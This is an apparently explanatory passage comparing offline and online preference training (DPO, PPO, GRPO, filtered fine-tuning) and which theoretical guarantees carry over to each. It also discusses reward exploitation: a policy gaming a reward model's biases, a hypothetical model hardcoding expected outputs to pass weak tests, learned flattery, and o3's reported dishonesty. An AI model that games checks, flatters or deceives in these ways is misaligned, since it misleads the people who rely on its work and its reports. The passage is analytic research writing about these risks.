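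Both results fit the prediction, but neither is decisive. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement, and a reward model that can't learn ROUGE-L would be a poor guide for online training under almost any theory. The two-word test is still relevant to the bandit view, which formally treats a summary of any length as a single choice, because online training helped only with the long summaries.

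In controlled experiments, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) also found that a separate preference model, or reward model, was a key reason repeated rounds of DPO beat a single offline round. The paper's offline method trains such a model and transfers its knowledge to the policy. It performed about as well as iterative DPO and took roughly 42% less training time, so much of the benefit of repeated rounds may not require repeated sampling.

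A poor reward model can reverse the result. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offline DPO improved the evaluation score by about 0.6 within 200 steps and kept the gain. Online DPO used the same reward model to score 16 new responses per prompt, and its evaluation score stayed within 0.2 of the starting point. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy exploited the reward model's biases. Offline DPO used the reward model only once, to label a fixed dataset, so the policy received no further feedback from it to exploit.

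New judgements of new responses, by contrast, add information. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that learning from the current policy's responses can be exponentially more efficient than any method that samples only from the starting model. Each round makes good responses more common, so the next round of comparisons can concentrate on them.

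### Which guarantees carry over

The policy-gradient formula applies to both bandits and long sequences of decisions. PPO, GRPO and filtered fine-tuning can rely on it as long as their samples come from the current policy. TRPO's improvement bound also carries over, although it is too loose to guarantee anything for long responses. Neither result applies to DPO, whose own guarantee concerns the optimum and holds only under the ideal conditions that Swamy and colleagues describe.

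Bandit theory also offers guarantees of efficient exploration, but only for algorithms that deliberately try actions whose rewards are uncertain. PPO doesn't do this, so describing preference fine-tuning as a bandit problem doesn't extend those guarantees to PPO.

Habits from supervised learning can also be risky. With a fixed dataset, a falling loss on held-out examples usually means progress. When the policy generates its own training data, each update changes the data used to compute the loss, so trainers have to track reward and test performance instead. This applies to filtered fine-tuning, despite its name, as much as to GRPO.

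### What to expect about reward-seeking

Whether a method is called reinforcement learning doesn't change which behaviour it strengthens. Suppose a programming task has weak tests, and a model sometimes passes them by writing the expected outputs directly into its code. GRPO makes this trick more likely, and so does filtered fine-tuning, because solutions that use the trick pass the filter and become training examples. Concerns about reward exploitation under reinforcement learning therefore apply to both methods.

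DPO on fixed pairs carries less of this risk. If people preferred flattering answers, the model will learn to flatter, but it can't be rewarded for a new trick it discovers during training. The risk returns when a trainer generates new pairs with the latest model and scores them automatically.

None of this settles whether a model comes to pursue reward as a goal. The reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the parameters, and a model can learn behaviour that gets a high reward without representing the reward or aiming for it. How likely a model is to form such a goal may depend on how much of its behaviour comes from reward and how much from imitating text. *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, treats the dishonesty of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as a fairly minor fault in the model's training set-up and focuses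 mainly on future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much more central role.

Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting on their own for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene. They also see continued learning as a safeguard, because people could correct a faulty reward when they noticed signs of harm. Today's preference fine-tuning, by contrast, uses short episodes, a frozen reward model and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which all limit how far a policy can optimize a flawed reward. Long-running agents trained on verifiable rewards, often without the penalty, have fewer of these limits.
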